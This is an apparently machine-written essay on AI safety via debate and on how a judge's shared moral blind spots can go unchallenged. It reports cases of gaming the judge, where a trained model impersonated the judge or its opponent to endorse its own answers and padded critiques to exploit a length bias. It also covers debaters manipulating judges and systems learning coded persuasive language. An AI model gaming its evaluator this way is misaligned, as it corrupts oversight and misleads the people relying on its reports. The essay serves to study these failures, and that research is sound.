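# When both sides of an AI debate exploit the judge's moral blind spots

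## How AI debate is meant to correct a judge's errors

AI debate is a method for training or supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model, usually one less capable than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

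Developers train such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, a person or another model rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the rater overlooks a flaw, training rewards the flawed answer and the model learns to produce more like it. Irving and colleagues wanted to give a second, equally capable model a reason to find the flaw and show it to the judge. This helps only when one debater can win by exposing the judge's error, and for some errors, neither debater has a reason to object.

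### The game

One round of debate, in the simplest version, runs as follows:

1. Two debaters, by convention Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner collects the reward at the loser's expense.

The last step makes the game zero-sum. If the judge picks Alice with probability *p*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *p*, so nothing they say can raise both debaters' chances of winning.

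Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one line of argument, and nothing about beaches or the price of flights. But if both debaters are strong and each chose their best arguments, this line is evidence of how the others would have gone, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play a single game.

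During training, the developer has one model repeatedly debate itself. This technique, called self-play, was used to train the strongest Go programs. It is useful because whenever Alice improves, Bob faces a harder opponent. After training, the developer can drop the debate and keep only the opening answer.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a judge *H* can perform only quick checks, meaning ones that take polynomial time. With a single system arguing its case, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an argument *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts?", which make up the class NP. With an opponent, the judge can settle whether some argument survives every reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). If the number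 of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most computer scientists believe is far larger than NP.

The theorem's proof picks a judge *H* to suit each problem, so *H* is right about the final step by construction. Real judges aren't chosen this way. If a judge holds a false moral premise and the debate comes down to that premise, perfect play leads to whatever answer follows from it.

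### Why lying should lose

The proposal's central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Its authors treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither has to lie, because debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one.

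The intuition behind debate is that a lie has to be consistent with everything around it. In the researchers' informal game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who could not see it. For example, Alice honestly says it is a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has to argue that it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below that spot, and the dispute narrows until revealing a single pixel can settle it. The honest player usually won.

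In the one formal experiment by Irving and colleagues, an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels, which two programs took turns revealing. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after debates in which the second program had to commit to its false digit in advance. Its mistakes with random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the false claims that fooled it in debates clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the program arguing for the true digit could not refute a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

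Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues also ask whether debate can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", but their experiments do not answer this question.

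### Consultancy, the comparison

To learn whether the opponent in a debate helps the judge, experimenters need a version without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenter assigns the expert the wrong answer half the time. On questions about texts that only the experts could read, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies with people. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in the human consultancies to the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent would want to bring up.

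Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where one model makes its case to one rater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy was 51.25% before they heard a lone expert and 48.75% after, which is no detectable change. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

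*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls consultancy a probably weak baseline, however, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. It also tests open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer, and open debate, where one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly and its opponent defends the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses a stricter comparison called double consultancy. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side rebuts the other, so any remaining advantage for debate has to come from the rebuttals.

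### Questions without an answer key

A developer who already has the right answers can train a model on them without a debate, but there is no answer key for questions about values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) assumes that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to ask people many questions about what is better or worse and train on the replies. These replies are faulty because people answer quickly, know too little and favour their own group. Irving and Askell want the answer a person would give with those biases pointed out, all relevant knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for actual people. Debate is meant to approximate this answer with less effort, by having the debaters raise the considerations that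 long reflection would have turned up.

Irving and Askell saw that debate could reduce a judge's bias or strengthen it. If a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone reveals her bias, her debates could come out unbiased. But if she is glad to hear statements that reinforce the bias, the best debaters would learn to make them, and her debates could end up more biased than her first opinion. They therefore describe debate as an amplifier, and suspect that it improves judgments above some threshold of judging ability and worsens them below it. They offer the threshold only as an intuition, say that it could vary widely between questions, and do not claim to know which side of it people fall on.

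Irving and Askell proposed an experiment on racial prejudice in hiring. It draws on a study in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name alone changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest having judges make the same decision after a short debate. If a debater argued against a candidate because of the name, judges might find the argument obviously racist, and some might then choose not to discriminate. That seems plausible if the debater makes the argument openly, but a skilled debater would have good reason not to. They warn in the same essay that systems trained on human approval might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it persuades. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post introducing the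 method to a general audience, had also listed debates on value-laden questions before biased judges among the tests still to run.

### Training on debate

Much of the work since then has measured how well judges do when they read a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) instead used debate to train a model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdict supplies the reward. The researchers chose competition mathematics because they could check the answers afterwards, but the debate runs never used the true answers in training.

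Alice and Bob are the same model (of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class) under different prompts, and each can reason privately before writing. Alice writes a solution to a problem, and Bob reads it and writes a critique. The judge, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged throughout, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − *r*, before any penalties for length or format. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without Bob, so that the judge saw only Alice's solution, and another on the true answers. The run without Bob resembles open consultancy, since Alice picks the answer she defends.

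On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate thus recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. In absolute terms this is about two percentage points, from three runs without Bob, four debate runs with differing settings and a single run on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues attach more weight to what happened after the peak. Without Bob, the reward kept climbing while accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy levelled off and stayed up, which matters to a developer who has no answer key and cannot tell when to stop training.

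The decline without Bob is a case of judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting flaws in the judge's judgment rather than by being right. Alice learned to insert passages in which she impersonated the judge or Bob and said her own solution was correct. By the time training was 30% complete, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

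Bob hacked the judge too. In early trials without a limit on his critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones, and because the judge favoured length, he eventually won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. The team had to cap Bob's visible output at 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking will probably happen by default in debate training unless something restrains the players. A drawback of the cap is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

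Two further results affect how far one can rely on Bob. The standard prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but the reward eventually overrode the instruction. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved just as he did under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whichever side it favoured. He could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he learned only slowly to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge stuck to its first assessment.

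Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that he may even lie, as long as Alice's answers are correct, because the developer keeps only her first answer. This standard is usable in mathematics, where someone can check Alice's answers. They want to extend the method to "fuzzy tasks", such as judgments of taste or open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues caution that debate may work differently for value judgments, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering one when there is no objective truth to base the verdict on.

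### What the argument takes for granted about the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The paper compares debate with an imaginary process that would follow up every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge (or a model of one) about each end point. This process would take far too many resources to run. But if debate training gives nearly the same results as the process would, and the process is nearly always right, then the agent's answers are nearly always right.

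Buhl and colleagues' argument for debate has a key assumption that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes do little damage because they should average out over training, but systematic ones do not, and a debater can learn to exploit them. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such errors with trial debates, but in fields where nobody can verify the answer, experimenters can only look for biases they already know of. How much systematic error would be tolerable is also an open question. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and they do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. They also limit it to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect moral and emotional bias to be less common, and exclude questions that involve value judgments.

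## What makes a judge's moral error a shared blind spot

Suppose an investor in Georgia in 1850 is choosing between two cotton plantations, and two debaters argue before him about which to buy. Alice says her plantation has better soil and an overseer who gets more work out of the slaves. Bob says his is nearer the port, and its slaves are younger and would fetch more at auction. The investor takes slavery for granted. An argument against it would count equally against both plantations, so neither debater makes one. The debate may well identify the more profitable plantation, but the investor will own slaves whichever one he buys.

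His acceptance of slavery is a shared moral blind spot. A moral view held by a judge is a shared blind spot in a given debate when three conditions hold:

1. The view is mistaken, and it bears on the question under debate.
2. The judge does not notice the mistake while reaching a verdict.
3. Neither debater can improve their chance of winning by raising it.

The third condition is that neither debater gains by challenging the mistaken view, meaning arguing that the judge should give it up. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks Alice when both debaters argue as well as they can without challenging the view. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be Alice's chance of winning if she challenges it, and *p*<sub>B</sub> her chance if Bob does, with the other debater replying as well as possible in each case. Alice gains from a challenge only if *p*<sub>A</sub> > *p*, and Bob only if *p*<sub>B</sub> < *p*,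 so the condition holds when *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *p* ≤ *p*<sub>B</sub>.

These probabilities depend on the answer set, the answers that the debate allows to win. If the investor were also considering a farm that pays its workers, the debater defending that farm might gain by attacking slavery, and the same prejudice would no longer be a shared blind spot. The definition doesn't depend on what the debaters themselves believe about slavery.

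The second condition, "does not notice", has to cover a judge who would feel uneasy if someone asked, but whose unease plays no part in the verdict. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who has studied how societies abandoned practices such as duelling and foot-binding, told Big Think that people usually "already know that it's wrong". In his account, many people in eighteenth-century Britain didn't think about what was happening in the holds of slave ships. A judge who is actively wondering whether she is prejudiced is in a better position, because she can discount her first reaction or put the question to the debaters.

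Training may make this condition easier to meet. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates AI systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do alignment research, but the same pressure would favour debaters who exploit a prejudice without making the judge suspicious.

### Errors of other kinds

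Random errors are the easiest to separate from blind spots because they tend to average out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models the human judge as a function that gives a probability distribution over answers to each question, since one person may answer differently on different days. A systematic error recurs when the same question is repeated, as when the investor accepts slavery every time, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions to avoid the error.

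The post then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. This would offer little protection if debaters steered towards questions people tend to get wrong, which the post acknowledges they might. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions that have no known answers. One reply was to pay for better answers, with larger teams, more expertise and more time. That would help with a moral question only if the extra people did not share the judge's prejudice.

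Missing information differs from a moral error because a judge who learns a new fact can use it without revising any of his values. If Bob's plantation floods every spring, Alice can win by telling the investor, just as the debater in the holiday example gained by mentioning the passport. Debaters may also leave out a fact that hurts both sides equally, such as a coming collapse in the price of cotton, but the judge could still use that fact if he learned it.

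In practice, the two kinds of error often occur together. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams compares two antisemites who advocate genocide. One believes that Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation, and the other believes that death is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Williams thinks neither is much guiltier than the other. But the difference matters for debate, because a debater can test the conspiracy claim against evidence, while the dispute about just punishment may never narrow to anything the judge can check.

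A one-sided bias favours one of the answers under debate. If the investor distrusts Northerners and the owner of Alice's plantation is from Boston, Alice can gain by exposing the prejudice, though she may still fail. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), very few judges noticed the bias that the experimenters had built into one debater's case. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the stories they heard, 119 sided with the biased debater, and only 55 could identify that debater afterwards. The second condition held here, but the third did not, because the biased debater's opponent stood to gain from pointing out the bias.

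Moral disagreement needn't involve a mistake. Two judges may understand each other's reasons and still weigh liberty against equality differently. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect some disagreements between people and cultures to persist even after ideal reflection. They suggest that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement should choose an action reasonable on either view, or hand the question back for more human deliberation. If everyone involved took a view for granted, there would be no disagreement to prompt that deliberation.

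Finally, a debater may change the judge's values instead of using them. Alice makes an appeal when she praises the overseer, because she invokes something the investor already accepts. If she persuaded a reluctant investor to accept slavery, she would give him a new prejudice. The definition covers only errors that the judge brings to the debate, although hearing the same appeal in hundreds of debates may strengthen his prejudice.

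### By what standard the judge is wrong

Slavery is a convenient example because few readers will dispute that the investor is mistaken. On questions that still divide people, we need an account of what would make the judge wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error in human supervision, alongside limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning. It doesn't define them, but it assumes that the outputs people rate have a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if the raters can't see it at the time. For code, that quality might be whether the program runs. For moral questions, there are at least three candidates, and each has a serious problem.

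One standard for judging moral error is the judge's own view after fuller reflection, the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell want debate to approximate. By this standard, the investor is wrong if he would reject slavery after such reflection. No one has to impose outside values on the judge, and experimenters can approximate the standard by giving people more time and better arguments and recording what they change their minds about.

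But some people might keep their prejudice however long they reflected. Williams finds it plausible that some Nazis sincerely believed they were doing right. If such a person's beliefs were consistent enough to survive every argument, they would not count as mistaken by this standard. Irving and Askell also quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing a person's biases may not reveal a settled set of values.

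Another candidate is the opinion of a wider or later population. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that today's preference data may contain moral blind spots, which AI systems trained on it could lock in. It proposes that AI systems learn from how human values have changed over time, citing the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress. Its benchmarks test how well AI systems track changes in values, predict future changes, and manage the feedback loop in which they influence the people whose values they learn.

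That loop also weakens the standard, because if future people get their moral views partly from AI systems trained on today's judges, their agreement with those judges proves little. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that strong AI could amplify whatever value systems are "lying around" and carry them into the future. Opinion can also deteriorate without AI. A German in 1925 who deferred to the prevailing opinion of 1938 would have become more wrong. A larger public today is not a safe guide either, since a whole society can be mistaken. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises this problem and points to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who asks which institutions and social practices make systematic moral error less likely. His question suggests looking at how a population formed its opinion as well as how many people share it.

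The last candidate is a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, now or later. Both the consistent Nazi and a misguided future society can be wrong by this standard, but there is no agreed way to find out what it is. Irving and Askell note that people dispute whether such a truth exists and say that, either way, it isn't yet available as a training target. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* concedes that talk of moral error depends on particular views in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are), which error theorists, for instance, reject.

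Someone who denies that there are moral truths can still use either of the other standards. Believers in moral truths still need evidence about what they are, which in practice comes largely from careful reflection and from comparing their views with other people's. So an experimenter who claims to have found a blind spot has to say which standard she is using, and she can measure the first two only approximately.

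### Whether the judge's values need correcting

One might object that debate should not correct the judge's values, because its purpose is to serve them. In one version of the holiday debate, a debater complains that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Nobody would call this appeal to a value the judge already holds manipulation. Irving and Askell describe alignment as making sure AI systems reliably do what people want. An AI system that set aside a person's values because it judged its own to be better would be alarming even if it were right. On this view, the investor asked which plantation to buy and got an answer that suited his aims.

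The usual reply is that people hold conflicting values. Appiah's example is duelling. In eighteenth-century England, the code of honour required a gentleman to risk killing someone over an accusation of lying, although the law and the Church forbade it. Gentlemen who wrote their wills the night before a duel admitted that the practice was crazy. In Appiah's retelling, Samuel Johnson told his biographer James Boswell that he couldn't explain why duelling was rational but still thought gentlemen should do it. If two debaters advised Johnson on which pistols to bring, both could appeal to his sense of honour, and his doubts about duelling would never come up. Their advice would serve one of his values at the expense of others that he might, on reflection, have put first.

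This reply is consistent with Irving and Askell's definition of "human values" as what moves people to choose, "suitably corrected by reflection". But the reply works only if the prejudice conflicts with something else the judge cares about, so it doesn't apply to a thoroughly consistent bigot. The stronger objection in his case is that his values harm other people. A taste for hot weather affects mainly the traveller, whereas the investor's values help to keep other people enslaved.

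### Williams's argument that we are probably making such a mistake

If moral blind spots were rare, a developer might reasonably hope that the judges had none. Williams argues that they are probably common, and that modern Western societies, the United States in particular, are probably committing a "moral catastrophe" without knowing it. By this he means wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and widely shared, so that many members of society bear some responsibility. His inductive argument has three premises:

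1. People can do grave wrong while following their own moral views and those of their society.
2. Almost every other society has done so. Williams mentions crusaders and colonisers who were proud of what they did, and says he doubts that any society but ours has avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture.
3. We have no better reason than those societies had to think our values are right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

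He concludes that we probably have major moral blind spots too.

A moral relativist would reject the first premise. Williams says he is writing mainly for fellow moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Some philosophers accept such truths but hold that an innocent mistake is never wrongdoing. Their objection matters less for AI debate, because a judge's error corrupts the training signal just as much whether or not the judge is to blame.

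The second premise has a subtler problem because Williams judges past societies by present values. If values drifted without improving, every generation would still find its ancestors mistaken. A reader commenting on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post that defends Williams, similarly argues that people a century from now may condemn us, but there is "no one true reference frame" from which to judge. Williams needs moral realism here too, to count the change since Roman times as progress.

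One objection to the third premise is that modern societies have better ways of finding their mistakes, such as science and a free press. Williams doubts that this makes us the exception. He expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

His second argument doesn't depend on history. A society can go wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, which promises bind, how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to punish, whom to help and what it owes the future. Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions that society is not catastrophically wrong. Then the probability that it is right on all of them is only

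0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 46%.

Williams considers this figure generous because he thinks a full list would be longer and some of the errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. If all 15 errors were mutually exclusive, the probability of having made none would fall to 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 25%. But moral errors may also cluster. If one sound way of thinking would lead a society to the right answer on every question, and its absence to errors on all of them, the probability of having made none could be as high as 95%. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate, so the calculation shows how small doubts add up but not how likely a catastrophe is.

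Neither argument identifies the mistake, so neither can show that a particular judge has a blind spot in a given debate. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume good judges have none. They also give a reason not to correct for blind spots by always leaning towards caution, since many of the possible errors lie in opposite directions. For example, a country may fight too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress, and a society rich and flexible enough to change course once it discovers its mistakes.

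### Appiah's signs

In a September 2010 *Washington Post* article, quoted in First Things' *Moral Blind Spots*, Appiah proposes three signs that later generations are likely to condemn a practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral defence. Third, its supporters avoid facts that would force them to face what they are part of, which he calls "strategic ignorance". His candidates were American prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and the treatment of the environment.

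If people have been making the case against a practice for centuries, a capable AI debater would probably know it, so if it didn't raise the case, ignorance would not be the reason. But Appiah also found that people had long known the moral arguments against the practices he studied, and that concern for their honour, rather than any new argument, finally moved them to change. He says this in a passage quoted in Barnes & Noble's write-up of *The Honor Code*, his book on moral revolutions. So a debater might state a sound, familiar objection and still not persuade the judge.

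Critics have found the signs too loose. The columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?*, argued that abortion fits all three, though Appiah didn't list it. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* made the same complaint and added that people find it hard enough to agree on what matters now without bringing in future generations. Ezra Klein and Matthew Yglesias applied the signs and chose meat, while Will Wilkinson chose criminal justice. Appiah himself warned that a movement such as Prohibition can look like abolition at the time and seem misguided later. First Things proposes a further sign, that the practice denies the human worth of some group. This would explain why slavery still horrifies people and alcohol doesn't, but it excludes animals.

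Appiah's signs may also miss the errors that are hardest to see. A blogger at *The Economist*, quoted in Big Think's *The March of Moral Progress*, suspected that most of us would be surprised by what our grandchildren condemn. In a footnote, Williams raises the possibility that each human brain might contain two minds, one in each hemisphere, with the dominant one giving the other orders. If so, the United States would have some 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. Appiah's signs would miss this error because few people have heard an argument against it and it has no defenders who could appeal to tradition.

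### Four candidates

We can apply the definition to current controversies without deciding who is right. For example, a school district might ask which of two pork suppliers to use, and the debaters might argue about price and taste. If pigs matter morally, the judge may be overlooking an enormous wrong. Williams calculates that if a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering 100 million pigs a year in the United States is a catastrophe. If only human beings matter, the judge has made no mistake, so there is no blind spot. On that view, a judge might instead err by comparing two costly animal welfare schemes without considering the families who will pay more for food.

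Abortion raises the same difficulty from both sides. Suppose a health agency asks which of two clinics should provide abortions. If a foetus has the same right to life as an adult, the judge is overlooking what Williams describes as the equivalent of about a million murders a year in the United States. Now suppose a charity asks which of two campaigns would persuade more women to continue unplanned pregnancies. If a foetus has no such right, the judge may be overlooking the careers and educations these women give up because their culture taught them they should. But in either debate, the judge has almost certainly heard the opposing view. If she has considered it and disagrees, she may be wrong, but she doesn't have a blind spot. The second condition holds only if she stops thinking about the dispute once the question is about clinics or campaigns.

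In questions about prisoners, it can be hard to tell a moral error from missing information. Suppose a state uses an AI debate to decide which of two companies should run a prison. Appiah points out that courts sentence people to imprisonment, not to rape or tuberculosis, both of which American prisons make more likely. A debate judge who agrees but doesn't know how common these are is missing information, while one who knows and doesn't mind, because the victims are criminals, holds a moral view that Appiah would call indefensible. Whether the United States imprisons too many people is more contentious. Williams estimates that at least 1.5 million prisoners would be free if it imprisoned people at the rate of countries such as Canada or the United Kingdom. But someone who believes that victims are owed harsher sentences would suspect the judge of being too lenient, not too harsh.

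The standards of error are hardest to apply to future people. Suppose a government asks which of two programmes would best use borrowed money over the next five years, and both debaters talk only about benefits to people now alive. If people not yet born count as much as the living, the judge has left out nearly everyone affected. If our duties are mainly to people who already exist, the mistake would lie in a different debate, one that compared two plans for settling other planets without mentioning people who are hungry today. We can't settle the matter by asking a wider population that includes future people, because they don't exist yet. A later population could settle it, but there would be no later population if the neglect led to human extinction.

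## When a debater has reason to expose the judge's prejudice

The investor choosing between two cotton plantations heard no argument against slavery, because neither debater would have gained by making one. The argument that debaters will often stay silent in this way has four premises:

1. Training teaches debaters to say whatever makes the judge more likely to pick them.
2. The judge holds a moral prejudice that she doesn't notice, and it influences her verdict.
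3. Neither debater can improve their chance of winning by challenging the prejudice.
4. Nobody else in the debate has a reason to challenge it.

If all four are true, the prejudice influences who wins, and the reward then trains the debaters to give answers that suit the prejudice.

Some evidence suggests that debaters learn to say whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward overrode an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and that a model trained without an opponent learned to exploit the AI judge in every set-up they tried. Their judge was marking mathematics, so the flaws were not moral ones. A debater might also have scruples from earlier training and object to a prejudice even when doing so lowers its reward, but a reward that penalizes objections would tend to train those scruples out of it.

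If Williams's arguments are sound, many judges probably have prejudices they don't notice. The standard game includes only two debaters and a judge, so nobody else can object unless a developer changes the rules. UK AISI wants the case for a debate method to hold even when the human judge is systematically wrong, and that may require changing the rules. The premise most open to dispute is that neither debater gains by objecting.

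### Why a zero-sum game does not guarantee an objection

Debate is zero-sum, so it seems that neither debater would stay silent about the other's appeal to the judge's prejudice. If such an appeal raises Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, it lowers Bob's from 50% to 35%. Bob should therefore want to expose it, and training should teach him how. Irving and colleagues apply this reasoning to cruder manipulation. If Alice tries to "mind hack" the judge by talking him into something dangerous, they expect that Bob can win by pointing out the attempt. The results of Kenton and colleagues also support this reasoning, since adding an opponent stopped the decline in accuracy that they saw when the judge heard only one side.

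Bob does want to undo Alice's advantage, as the objection says. Exposing the prejudice is one way to do that, but it works only if the judge then thinks less of Alice's argument. A judge has no wish to defend a verdict he learns Alice has forged in his name, but if he learns that she has appealed to one of his moral views, he may think she made a good point. Bob may then do better by making an appeal of his own. If the prejudice supports both answers equally, Alice has no advantage to undo.

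Both debaters gain from a prejudice in the sense that either would win less often if they alone stopped appealing to it. They can't both win more often, because the game is zero-sum. If both appeal to the prejudice with equal skill, each wins half the time, just as they would if neither did. But if Alice stops and Bob doesn't, her chance of winning falls to 35%.

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But the debaters would be no better off if they both stopped appealing to the judge's prejudice, so they have no reason to seek a truce. Their appeals harm the judge and the people affected by her verdict. Economists have described competing firms that similarly stay silent about their customers' mistakes.

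Debaters can stay silent about the judge's prejudice without colluding. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but they worried that the pair would then agree on a consistent set of lies. Keeping the game zero-sum removes the reason for such an agreement, but it doesn't give either debater a reason to mention something that doesn't affect who wins.

A debater has no reason to accept a loss today in order to have a better judge tomorrow. Suppose Alice could make the judge less prejudiced, but would lose this debate by doing so. In later debates, a less prejudiced judge would help whichever side the prejudice used to hurt. That side would be Bob's as often as Alice's, so she could expect no gain to make up for her loss. Irving and colleagues make the more general point that letting debaters remember earlier debates doesn't change the best way to play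 a zero-sum game.

### Earlier warnings about the judge

When Irving and colleagues first proposed debate, they thought the best play would probably include attempts to influence the judge's belief bias. They expected this to help if such a bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to do harm otherwise. Irving and Askell later applied similar reasoning to prejudice when they warned about judges who like to hear their biases reinforced.

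The computer engineer Wei Dai argues more broadly that AI researchers shouldn't assume the people in their schemes are safe. An image classifier can work well on ordinary photographs and fail on one altered slightly to fool it. Wei Dai suspects that human values are similar. They lead to sensible judgments in the narrow range of situations people are used to, but may lead to more or less random ones outside it. An AI system that searches for what people most want could find the cases where their values fail, even if it is trying to help.

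He also describes how the values of a person supervising an AI system might go wrong. She may give too much weight to the ideology of her time and too little to other moral concerns. She may also have no interest in hearing arguments against her beliefs, which would make her unlikely to correct the first error.

These warnings apply to any AI system that learns from human approval, even one with no opponent. An argument that debate fails too must also show that the opponent won't object. That depends on the payoffs, and in at least three situations the opponent has no incentive to object. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

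### When every answer contains the prejudice

In 1833, Britain passed a law abolishing slavery in most of its colonies, and paid the slaveholders. The government first proposed to lend them £15 million, but after their representatives protested, it granted them £20 million instead. The people they had enslaved received nothing. Most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", without wages for most of the working week, until 1838.

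In a hypothetical AI debate, Alice defends the loan and Bob the grant, and the judge is a member of Parliament choosing between the two plans. The judge makes two moral mistakes. He believes that slaveholders deserve payment for losing their human property, and it doesn't occur to him that the enslaved deserve any. One debater has a reason to attack the first mistake, even though both plans give money to slaveholders and neither gives any to the enslaved.

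Suppose the judge scores each plan, and that the higher-scoring plan is more likely to win, with its chances improving as the gap between the scores widens.

| | Loan (Alice) | Grant (Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and practicality | 5 | 3 |
| Slaveholders' supposed right to payment | +1 | +4 |
| **Judge's score** | **6** | **7** |
| Score if he denies the slaveholders' right | 5 | 3 |
| Score if he accepts that the enslaved are owed payment | 3 | 4 |

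Bob starts one point ahead because a gift satisfies the slaveholders' supposed right better than a loan does. If Alice persuades the judge that slaveholders have no such right, she goes from one point behind to two points ahead. So she has a good reason to attack the judge's belief in that right, and the debate may correct it.

Suppose instead that she persuades him that the enslaved are owed payment. Neither plan pays them, so he takes three points off each. Bob is still one point ahead, so neither debater has gained.

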